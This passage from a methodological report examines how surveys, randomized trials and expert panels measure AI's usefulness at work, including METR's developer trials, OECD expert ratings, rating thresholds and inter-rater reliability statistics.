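The kind of work people do probably explains part of the gap. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that the time workers say AI saves them rises steeply with education, income and seniority, and varies widely between industries. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours reported saved. Highly educated staff at a technology company would therefore probably report large savings even if they were no more skilled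 with AI than other people in similar jobs.

Anthropic has also rebuilt its work around AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. It also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as they adopted new AI tools. So the staff's high ratings have some basis in what happened at the company, but an office worker with a chatbot and no such agents could truthfully give a much lower rating. The staff may also have had access to stronger models than the public.

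Other reasons for the gap between staff and public have nothing to do with how well AI works. People who expect AI to transform work are more likely to take a job at an AI company, where they benefit if its products look valuable. The two surveys also differed. The staff answered an internal poll, while the 10,980 US adults came from an opt-in online panel. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. If that range applies to the Nobel question, the 39% would be 31% to 34% of everyone asked. The staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions.

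A researcher could find out how much of the gap comes from experience by comparing people in the same occupation inside and outside Anthropic. The staff poll covered every department, so it presumably included lawyers, recruiters and accountants. If Anthropic's accountants reported much larger savings than accountants elsewhere, differences in the kind of work would be a poor explanation, but access to better tools or an interest in the company's success could still explain the result.

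The question matters a good deal for economic estimates. In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, researchers ran each person's answers through Anthropic's economic model. The median US adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about time savings contributed more to this difference than anything else the survey asked about.

Even an accurate answer about a suitable task says little about a whole job. Suppose suitable tasks make up a share *a* of someone's working time, and AI cuts the time they take to a fraction *r* of what it was. The job then takes

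1 − a + ar

of its former time. If AI cuts suitable tasks to a quarter of the time and they make up 30% of the job, the whole job takes 77.5% as long as before. The employee could correctly report that AI makes a task four times as fast and still save less than a quarter of the week.

Claude's users also seem to rate AI highly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an Anthropic survey in which half of those surveyed said AI could already handle half their work. Employed US adults in the August survey expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, on average. But people whose work suits Claude are more likely to use it, so this comparison has the same problem as the one with Anthropic's staff.

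### A trial that timed the work

None of these surveys measured whether AI saved the time people said it did. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, did so in a trial from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. They had worked on their project for five years on average.

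The developers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features. The tasks took two hours on average. For each one, the developers forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's models of the time. They logged their hours and usually recorded their screens.

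The researchers also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. They gave the experts detailed information about the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and offered to pay more for accurate forecasts. The table applies each group's estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
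| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The economists, machine-learning experts and developers all expected AI to save time, but it made the work take 19% longer. The developers came closest. The machine-learning experts were no more accurate than the economists, although the experts presumably knew far more about AI.

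These developers were ideal raters by the usual standards. They were judging their own work, in code they knew better than almost anybody, and 93% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT before. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual time (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without). They could therefore tell long tasks from short ones, but they could not predict how AI would change the time a task took.

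Experience during the trial hardly improved the developers' estimates. They did about 15 tasks each, more than half of them with AI allowed. Their estimate of the time saved fell from 24% to 20%, which reduced its distance from the measured result from 43 percentage points to 39.

Part of the problem may be that nobody does the same task both with and without AI. A developer who takes 119 minutes to fix a bug with AI never finds out that it would have taken 100 minutes without it, so a mistaken belief that AI saved time goes uncorrected. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which might make the time seem shorter, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence on this unclear. A credit analyst who drafts a loan report with AI has the same problem, unless somebody randomly assigns similar reports to be done with or without it.

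The trial doesn't show whether heavy users judge AI better than light users. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and they were slowed down about as much as the others. This published comparison measures speed, so it doesn't show whether the experienced Cursor users made better forecasts. With 16 developers, a difference in forecasts would have to be very large to be convincing.

The developers' mistake was also about time saved, which isn't the same as what AI can do. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that AI agents of the time could often write the core of a solution for these projects without help, while leaving out tests, documentation or other things the projects required. So a developer might have been right that AI could do most of a task but wrong that it would save them time. There was moderate evidence that AI slowed the developers more on tasks they knew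 how to do well. An average worker new to the code might have saved time where an expert lost it, so an expert asked about time savings has to imagine someone less skilled.

### What METR found later

The 19% slowdown comes from a small group of experts using early-2025 tools on unusually large and demanding projects. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work through a programming task by themselves. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks.

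In February METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group. The interval for the returning developers also includes the 24% saving that the original group had wrongly forecast for early 2025, so that forecast may have been about right for tools that came out some months later.

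METR doesn't trust the new figures much either, and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

For example, a developer might have ten equally long tasks, where AI would save 5% of the time on seven and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured saving is 5%, although the average over all ten is 27.5%.

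METR's argument depends on developers' beliefs about which tasks AI speeds up, and the earlier trial gave reason to distrust such beliefs. If developers held back tasks on which AI saved no more time than usual, leaving those tasks out would do little harm. But the argument depends only on developers recognizing the tasks where AI helps most, which people can do even when they are far too optimistic about AI in general. The German tax advisors, for example, could rank occupations well while disagreeing with the experts about the percentages. A task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two is also hard to miss.

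The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One of its participants wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he hadn't submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also warned that citing the result a few months later would be a mistake, because the models were improving quickly.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the second experiment and found time savings of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. One calculation gives 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favour large savings to explore how much the missing tasks and developers might matter.

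AI users report much larger speedups. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. This is equivalent to taking 67% less time, compared with 38% at the favourable end of the interval for the returning developers. The respondents were different people using later tools, and the experiment had lost many of the tasks where AI helps most, so both figures could be roughly right. But METR itself is cautious about the size of the survey estimates. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial wrongly believed they were saving time.

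METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey, so people who study AI for a living don't always give high ratings. METR suggests that its staff had in mind the earlier findings of a gap between perceived and measured gains. The staff may have overcorrected, since the slowdown was measured more than a year before the survey.

The contrast with Anthropic's staff suggests that the kind of experience matters. Using AI every day shows someone what it produces, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. A survey could let raters compare the two by having them do a few tasks with AI and a few without, chosen at random, and showing them the times before they rate anything. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves ratings of other tasks.

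### From one task to the next

No rater has tried AI on all the tasks in a survey, so raters guess how it would do on the rest from where they have seen it succeed and fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of guessing. They collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their beliefs about where else a language model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. The examples covered 79 tasks from two collections of test questions for language models.

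The researchers call the pattern in these guesses the *human generalization function*. It takes what someone has seen a model do and gives their belief about what it will do next. They found that people's guesses were consistent enough for software to predict, which makes sense because we make such guesses about other people all the time. Someone who can explain a difficult accounting rule can almost certainly add up a column of figures, but a language model that explains the rule well might still get the sum wrong.

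A more capable model can therefore do worse on the work people choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues found that this could happen with models such as GPT-4, especially when mistakes are costly. Suppose a lender gains one point for each loan file an AI handles correctly and loses ten for each one it gets wrong. (The numbers are invented.) A weak model makes so many obvious mistakes that analysts give it only ten very simple files, and it gets them all right, for a score of 10. A stronger model impresses them, so they give it 50 files and it gets 45 right:

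45 − (5 × 10) = −5

The stronger model is better at loan files in general, but the analysts' guesses about where it would succeed were worse.

The experiment used models that are more than two years old, and newer ones may succeed and fail at different things. The result still suggests that more experience with AI needn't improve raters' predictions. Seeing a model solve a hard problem may make someone more confident about other problems, including some that it will get wrong. If people generalise in similar ways, they will share a bias.

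It also suggests asking raters which tasks they have seen AI attempt, not just how often they use it. A rater's guess about AI's ability to do credit analysis is probably more reliable if they have seen it work on a few loan files than if they have seen it write thousands of lines of code.

### Who forecast AI progress best

Forecasts are easier to score than ratings of tasks because many include a date and a number. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.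 Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

Todd says his forecasts were better than most but still too cautious. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for company leaders' hype. But when he used existing trends to forecast AI's abilities by the end of 2026, his figures were too low.

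Todd's comparison is the best evidence that people close to AI judge its capabilities more accurately. The ranking is almost the reverse of what a sceptic would expect, since the people with the most to gain from high expectations were the most accurate. This should also make researchers hesitate before discounting a rater's answers just because the rater works for an AI company.

This is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because most forecasts about AI in those 18 months depended on how fast AI would improve in general. AI improved faster than most people expected, so optimists did well on nearly every question, whatever their reasons for optimism. Someone who knew nothing about AI but doubled every estimate would also have done well. Company leaders also knew about models that outsiders hadn't seen, and had some control over when those models were released.

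The period Todd scored began in the spring of 2025, while METR was timing its developers. Machine-learning experts overestimated what AI was doing for those developers at the time, and AI experts underestimated how much it would improve over the following year and a half. These were different people, but one person could easily make both mistakes. An expert might think AI can do 50% of the tasks in an office when it can do 40%, and expect it to gain ten percentage points in a year. If it gains 30 and reaches 70%, the expert's forecast of 60% will be too low, even though their rating of the present was too high.

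Judging present AI systems and forecasting future ones require different knowledge. A forecaster needs to know roughly how fast models are improving, and people inside AI companies are well placed to know this. Someone rating today's AI on credit analysis needs to know how it handles messy accounts and what a loan committee will accept. Superforecasters who don't follow AI closely may be good at neither, even if they forecast other subjects well.

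The 2030 expectations of Anthropic's staff and the public are forecasts too, and nobody can score them yet. The public's expectations may not be very settled. When the polling firm Morning Consult asked 7,613 US adults the same questions in September 2026, the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month. A researcher choosing raters for a survey of today's AI would learn more by testing them on tasks for which experts in the work have already graded an AI system's output.

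## How the question and the rating threshold change the answer

Two people with equal knowledge of credit analysis and of what AI can do may read the same AI-written report and still disagree about whether AI can do the task, because one is asking whether the report is useful and the other whether a lender could rely on it as it stands. Most surveys use a scale with several levels, and researchers choose the lowest rating that counts as "AI can do this task."

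Suppose a credit analyst needs two hours to write up a loan application. An AI system drafts the report in a minute, and the analyst spends 40 minutes correcting it. Three of the main scales would treat this draft differently:

| Scale | Likely rating | Can AI do the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-point automatability (Duckworth and colleagues) | 3, mostly automatable with a human still needed | Yes if 3 is enough, no if it takes a 4 |
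| Time saved at equal quality (*GPTs are GPTs*) | 67% saved | Yes, because the threshold is 50% |
| Nine-point manager's view (Mertens and colleagues) | 5, useful with moderate edits | No, because the threshold is 7 |

The disagreement can also run the other way. If the draft needed no edits but the analyst had to spend 100 minutes checking every figure before signing it, a manager would accept the report as it was, but AI would have saved only 17% of the time, far short of 50%.

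Moving the threshold on a single scale can change the result just as much. To choose tasks for their survey, Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only language model could save on each O*NET task. They kept the 11,768 of 18,786 tasks (63%) with an estimated saving of more than 10%. In *GPTs are GPTs*, which required a saving of at least 50%, GPT-4 marked only 14% of tasks as exposed to a language model alone.

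Those two figures differ in more than the threshold. The newer instructions also assumed a model that could take in far more text and allowed for improvements expected within one to two years. But many tasks probably fall between 10% and 50%, so they count as a "yes" in one study and a "no" in the other. A low threshold makes sense for deciding which tasks are worth testing, but quoting the 63% as the share of tasks that AI can do would be misleading.

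### One set of ratings, three headlines

In the survey itself, experienced workers graded finished AI answers to sample assignments. They were asked how a manager would view each answer, on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Not useful: needs complete, extensive or substantial rework |
| 4 to 6 | Useful after major, moderate or minor edits |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient without edits |
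| 8 | Average quality without edits |
| 9 | Superior quality without edits |

Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as success in their main results, and also report results for 8 and 9. For each threshold, they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to how long the assignment takes a person:

log-odds of success = a + b × log₁₀(T)

Here T is the time in minutes, and log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The table uses the values of a and b from the first version of the paper, published in March 2026.

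| Threshold | a | b | One-hour task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, minimally sufficient | 1.09 | −0.31 | 63% | 56% |
| 8, average | 0.62 | −0.30 | 52% | 45% |
| 9, superior | −0.56 | −0.23 | 28% | 24% |

For a one-hour task and a threshold of 7, the log-odds are 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(60), or about 0.54, which gives 63%. The paper doesn't state the unit of time, but minutes fit its other results and hours don't. The median assignment took 2.75 hours. With T in minutes, the formula gives a 60% chance of success at that length, which matches the share of all answers that scored 7 or more. With T in hours, it would give 72%. (The July version, with many more ratings, gives almost the same results for a one-hour task: 63%, 53% and 29%.)

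These ratings support several accurate claims about how well AI does one-hour text-based tasks. A journalist could report that AI can do nearly two-thirds of them, that it does average or better work only about half the time, or that it falls short of superior work in more than 70% of cases. A company selling AI might prefer to say that its product is useful, which is easier to support because at least 90% of the answers in the survey scored 4 or more, meaning they were useful at least after editing.

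The choice of threshold matters more here than the length of the task. At a threshold of 7, lengthening a task from one hour to eight lowers the success rate by about seven percentage points. Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 lowers the rate for a one-hour task by 11 points. Lengthening that task to about 29 hours would produce the same drop.

A score of 7 means that AI's work is minimally sufficient but below the quality of a typical worker's, which starts at 8. That may be enough for a summary that tells a colleague what is in a loan file. For the report a committee uses to decide whether to lend, 8 seems a more sensible minimum.

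Raters can interpret even clear labels differently. The workers had to imagine a manager, and some managers are stricter than others. In the July version, 60% of all answers scored at least 7 and 49.7% scored at least 8. If every worker had been one point stricter, the headline figure would have fallen from 60% to about 50% with no change in the AI's work.

The threshold also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years for minimally sufficient work and every 3.2 to 4.5 years for superior work, so progress looks slower for superior work. But progress looks faster for superior work when they measure the length of task AI can complete at a fixed success rate, which doubles every 1.6 months for superior work and every 2.7 months for minimally sufficient work.

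The second measure is sensitive to the shape of the curve. When success hardly depends on task length, a small improvement brings much longer tasks up to the same success rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer the first measure.

### From answers to occupations

Researchers often apply a second threshold when they describe whole occupations. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used part of the same survey to check whether language models grade work as workers do. In its test sample of 4,501 ratings, workers gave 61.1% of the answers a score of 7 or more. More than half of the sampled answers were acceptable in 68.7% of 307 occupations.

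Someone could easily quote either figure as the share of work that AI can do. They differ because the majority rule ignores how far an occupation is above or below one half. In this invented example, workers rate ten answers from each of three occupations, and 18 of the 30 are always acceptable:

| Acceptable answers out of ten in each occupation | Share of answers | Share of occupations with a majority |
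|---|---|---|
| 8, 7 and 3 | 60% | 67% |
| 6, 6 and 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 10, 4 and 4 | 60% | 33% |

An occupation with six acceptable answers counts the same as one with ten, and an occupation with four counts the same as one with none. In the real data, differences in the number of answers per occupation don't explain the gap. When Lyu and Thompson gave every occupation equal weight, the share of acceptable answers rose only from 61.1% to 61.6%.

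The 68.7% is also weak evidence of which occupations AI handles well. The median occupation had only two sample assignments, with about five AI answers to each. Suppose AI were equally good at every occupation, with a 61% chance that any given answer was acceptable. With ten independent answers per occupation, the chance of at least six acceptable ones would be about 66%, so roughly two-thirds of occupations would pass and one-third would fail by chance alone.

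This is only a rough comparison, since some occupations had more answers and the same worker rated all the answers to an assignment. But Lyu and Thompson also found that only 102 of the 307 occupations were clearly above or below one half. Any list that sorted the other 205 into occupations AI "can" and "can't" do would partly reflect which assignments happened to be in the sample.

### The OECD's trials with computer scientists

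In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran two trials that showed how much trouble an underspecified question can cause. Kalamova describes them in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. The ratings are badly out of date, but the difficulties the raters had are still relevant.

In July 2022, 12 computer scientists rated 13 assignments taken from German and US vocational tests. The assignments covered six occupations and included giving a manicure, designing a product and working with metal. The experts had a week to answer online and then met for a three-hour discussion. For each assignment, they answered the question "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out the task?" They could choose 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "don't know", where 0% meant "No, AI cannot do it" and 50% meant "Maybe".

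These options combine what AI can do with how sure the expert is. An average of 50% could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the experts were certain AI could do the task and half were certain it couldn't. The averages for the 13 assignments ranged from 10% to 92%. The experts also differed a lot, with one averaging 30% across the assignments and another 73%.

To measure agreement, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as "no" and 75% and 100% as "yes". At least seven of the 12 experts gave the same answer on nine assignments, judging four feasible and five not. Kalamova calls this a full consensus, but up to five experts could have disagreed on each. A stricter rule, such as nine out of 12, could not have increased the number of agreed assignments.

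Some of the disagreement came from vague task descriptions. One task was to build a 3D computer model of a part, but the description left out whether the part was a cup or a car. Experts who knew little about metalwork or cosmetology searched the internet to find out what the work involved. Others made their own assumptions, so they may in effect have been rating different tasks.

Most assignments with short descriptions got higher ratings. In cosmetology, the experts' average confidence was 35% for a briefly described manicure and 19% for a hair treatment described at length. A short description may make work look easier by leaving out the hard parts. But the manicure may actually be easier, and Kalamova points out that it also raises fewer safety concerns. The OECD would have needed to describe the same assignment both ways to tell these explanations apart.

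Two months later, the OECD tried to make the question more precise. It dropped four assignments and asked the experts about the abilities that each of the remaining nine required, such as understanding language, logical reasoning or dexterity. For each ability, the experts used a three-level scale to rate the level that AI had reached and the level a person would need for the assignment. The idea was that computer scientists could judge abilities without knowing much about an occupation such as cosmetology.

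The experts liked the aim but struggled with the ratings. They found the categories vague and the levels confusing, especially what counted as "human-level". They also weren't sure whether to rate AI's ability in general or only as far as the assignment required. Many answered "don't know" when asked how good AI was.

Kalamova gives no figure for the second trial that corresponds to the nine out of 13, so we can't tell whether agreement improved. The experts also no longer said how confident they were that AI could do a whole assignment. Instead, the OECD calculated the share of required abilities in which they thought AI was good enough. Compared with the first trial, this made AI look better at some assignments and worse at others. The experts generally doubted that AI met the requirements in any of the broad areas of ability.

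That calculation has a serious weakness, which Kalamova partly acknowledges. If cutting hair requires five abilities and AI is good enough at four, the score is 80%, but AI still can't do the task if the fifth is holding the scissors. The OECD concluded that work tasks were too complex to rate well this way and decided to look for other uses for them.

### Experts and the OECD's capability indicators

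In June 2025, the OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which describe AI's abilities on a five-level scale in each of nine areas, including language, problem solving and social interaction. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, level 1 covers tasks that existing AI is widely thought to have solved, and level 5 means matching a person's performance in real-world settings.

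More than 50 experts contributed to the OECD's indicators over five years. The indicators combine expert judgement with formal tests and benchmark results, whereas the 2022 trials used only expert ratings. Experts who match test results to a described level have less to imagine than experts who have only a task description. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators up to date with public evidence as a priority for 2026.

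The OECD's levels also set a threshold, because each describes what AI systems can do "accurately and consistently". A system whose answers are acceptable 63% of the time would probably not count as consistent, although a survey could report that it succeeds at most tasks. A lender would need someone to read all 100 reports to find the 37 that weren't good enough.

The OECD (2026) has since linked the indicators to occupations to estimate each occupation's exposure to AI. This again requires judging which abilities a job needs, one of the things the experts struggled with in 2022.

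### What a rater needs to be told

Many of the experts' complaints in the OECD trials were about missing information. They didn't know whether to imagine a general-purpose system or one built for the task, or whether it would work alone or assist a person. A capability question should specify at least the system, its tools, the required quality, the amount of human help and the cost.

The term "current AI" is too vague unless the question names a system or gives a date. The OECD told its experts to consider techniques that research had already demonstrated, even if nobody used them in practice. It also allowed for "reasonable advance preparation". One expert may take that phrase to mean a week of adjustments and another a year of engineering.

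The tools an AI can use can matter as much as the AI system itself. Mertens and colleagues asked GPT-4 for separate ratings of a text-only model, a model connected to other software, and a model that could also handle images, audio and video. For credit analysis, the rater also needs to know whether the AI can open the borrower's accounts and look up a credit report. In the survey of finished work, every assignment included all the information the AI needed. A credit analyst may spend half a day getting such information from the borrower, so a question about the whole task should make clear whether the task includes that step.

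A survey has to say what counts as a good result and who decides. In the instructions for GPT-4, "equal quality" meant that an independent expert couldn't tell from the result whether a person had used AI. "Better than a human" is much less clear, since it could mean more accurate or just faster. Some of the OECD's experts noticed that they expected more of people than of AI when a task involved social interaction. A rater with this habit might accept how an AI spoke to a nervous borrower but criticize a colleague for the same conversation.

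In its instructions for rating O*NET tasks, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) distinguishes the percentage of working time AI could save from the percentage of the task it could complete from start to finish to an acceptable professional standard. If a person must substantially revise a draft, that part doesn't count as completed.

A third question in the same instructions is less successful. It asks for the percentage of the task on which people keep an advantage, which includes work that people do more effectively, work that the law reserves for them, and work that loses its value if AI does it. A rating of 40% could therefore mean that AI isn't good enough yet or that the law doesn't allow it to do the work.

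Cost is the easiest of the five to forget. The OECD's experts pointed out that a specialised system might do a job well and still cost more than the workers it replaces. Suppose a credit analysis system costs $200,000 to set up and saves $100 on each file, so that it pays for itself after 2,000 files. A bank with 20,000 applications a year would reach that number in about five weeks, while a small lender with 200 a year would need ten years. Both could agree that AI can do the task. If a survey doesn't mention cost, some raters will answer "no" because they are thinking of the small lender.

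These details make a question longer, and raters with dozens of tasks to rate may skim it. Researchers can put the details that apply to every task in the general instructions, as *The Delegation Divide* does with its description of AI agents. Then only task-specific details need to appear beside each task.

For credit analysis, the complete question might ask raters to consider the best AI agent on sale to the public on December 1, 2026, with access to the borrower's accounts, credit reports and a spreadsheet program. The agent gets no help after it receives an application, and it may spend up to $20 on each one. If it wrote reports on 100 ordinary small-business loan applications, how many would a loan committee accept, without edits, as work of at least average quality? If a rater answers 55, readers can decide whether that is enough to say that AI can do the task. A lender could also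 check the rater's estimate by giving the agent 100 applications.

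## How many raters each task needs

If two experienced credit analysts answer that question about loan reports with 55 and 80, their average is 67.5, but two other analysts might have averaged 40. Adding raters makes the average more reliable, but each one costs money. The number a survey needs depends on how much its raters differ, which researchers usually report with one of two statistics.

### Two ways to measure agreement

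*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement about each item with the disagreement to expect if ratings had nothing to do with the items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For a numerical scale, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever items they belong to. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if two ratings of the same loan report differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random.

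The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from consistent differences between items:

ICC = V(items) / [V(items) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V(rest) is the remaining variance, such as from one rater's odd reaction to one report. This formula, ICC(2,1), is for a single rater. The formula for the average of k raters, ICC(2,k), divides V(raters) and V(rest) by k, so it gives a higher value whenever the single-rater value is between 0 and 1.

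In this invented example, two analysts grade three AI-written loan reports from 1 to 5:

| Report | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 5 | 3 |

The analysts agree completely about which report is best and by how much, but B is always two points stricter. Dₒ and Dₑ are both 4, so alpha is 0. The single-rater ICC is 1 / (1 + 2 + 0), or 0.33. Another form of the ICC, which ignores differences in strictness, is 1. If B had been even stricter, alpha would have been negative, although the two would still have ranked the reports identically.

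Strictness can be ignored when picking the best report, but it matters when counting the reports that score 4 or more, because A would pass two and B would pass none.

Both statistics also depend on how much the items differ. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four experts graded 24 counselling sessions. Two experts gave the same score 47% of the time and were within one point of each other 97% of the time, and alpha was 0.52. For six sessions from another set, the percentages were nearly as high, at 42% and 94%, but alpha was only 0.24. The ratings of those six sessions varied little, so even small disagreements were large by comparison. For the same reason, a survey limited to office tasks may report a lower alpha than one that also includes welding, even if its raters are just as careful.

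### What each extra rater adds

If one rater's ratings have reliability r, the *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the set of 24 counselling sessions, the single-rater ICC was 0.53. For the average of four experts' ratings, the formula gives 0.82, which matches the value the study reports. A paper could quote either figure for the same ratings, so readers need to know whether the ICC is for a single rater or for the average of all four.

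Solving the formula for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)]

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models draw, uses this rule to set the number of raters per drawing. In earlier data on the creativity of drawings, r was 0.39, so five raters would be enough for a reliability of 0.75. But r could differ for new drawings, so the plan begins with a pilot of 30 drawings and allows for uncertainty in its estimate of r. That led to 12 raters per drawing. A survey of work tasks could similarly ask ten people to rate 30 tasks before deciding how many raters to recruit for the rest.

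### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental-health problems, without knowing which AI model had written each response. They used five-point scales for eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. Before they started, they spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing them.

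The psychiatrists' overall single-rater ICC was 0.269. For three raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.52, which matches the averaged value Jafari and colleagues report. Reaching 0.8 would take 11 psychiatrists. The table compares these ratings with those of the counselling sessions and the drawings.

| What people rated | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
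| How clearly the AI stated its limits (psychiatrists) | 0.087 | 0.22 | 42 |
| All eight qualities together (psychiatrists) | 0.269 | 0.52 | 11 |
| Creativity of drawings | 0.39 | 0.66 | 7 |
| Helpfulness of counselling sessions | 0.53 | 0.77 | 4 |

The overall value of 0.269 is higher than the values for six of the eight qualities, probably because the pooled calculation also counts differences between the qualities. If everyone scores relevance higher than empathy, for instance, they will seem to agree more.

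Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that they disagreed because they held different principles. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. The third cared most about cultural context, because a response that suits one community might be wrong for another.

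The psychiatrists disagreed most about how clearly the AI stated its limits. The third psychiatrist gave a high grade only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. The first was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the first had given a 4.

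Alpha for this quality was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But a large difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative, as the loan reports show, and a rater who gives nearly every response a 2 is hardly ranking them.

Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger panel wouldn't resolve such disagreements. The calculation that 11 psychiatrists would reach 0.8 is compatible with this, because the formula only describes how stable the average would be. The average can be stable even if the panel is split between people who think that an AI must always identify itself and people who don't. The formula also assumes that the additional raters resemble the first three, and a sample of three reveals little about how common each view is among psychiatrists.

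The evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle is strong for the AI's limits but weaker for the other qualities. Each psychiatrist graded each response only once, so nobody knows how consistent their scores would have been if they had graded it again. They also explained their scores after grading, and people can find principles to justify scores they gave on a hunch.

A more precise scale might have removed some of the disagreement. If it had specified whether a response must include a statement that it came from an AI, the first and third psychiatrists would probably have given similar scores. They would have applied the same standard, even though their opinions about what is right would not have changed.

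The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some subjects than others. Their scores differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for responses about ADHD-related behaviour. A survey that gives every task the same number of raters will therefore measure some tasks less precisely than others. Jafari and colleagues suggest treating strong disagreement as a sign that a case needs closer human review. A task survey could similarly start with three raters per task and recruit more where their scores are far apart.

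### What the task surveys report

Shao and colleagues report alphas for the experts' ratings in WORKBank, the database that compares workers' and AI experts' ratings. Alpha was 0.539 for ratings of what AI can automate and 0.511 for ratings on the Human Agency Scale. These values are comparable to a single-rater ICC because alpha measures how closely individual ratings agree. With two experts per task, the minimum in the study, the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average ratings a reliability of about 0.70 for automation and 0.68 for the Human Agency Scale. Four experts per task would be enough for a reliability of 0.8 on both.

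But the experts didn't only rate independently. Additional reviews ensured that the ratings of each task had a standard deviation of at most 1, and Shao and colleagues don't say whether they calculated alpha before or after those reviews. It could make a big difference, as in this invented case where two experts rate five tasks:

| Task | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
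| 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| 5 | 5 and 2 | 4 and 3 |
| **Alpha** | **0.34** | **0.75** |

Changing the ratings of one task more than doubles alpha. The experts may have had good reasons to change them, such as one having misread the task. But an alpha of 0.75 wouldn't predict how well two new experts would agree before talking to anyone. If WORKBank's figures are based on ratings from after the reviews, the reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.68 are too high.

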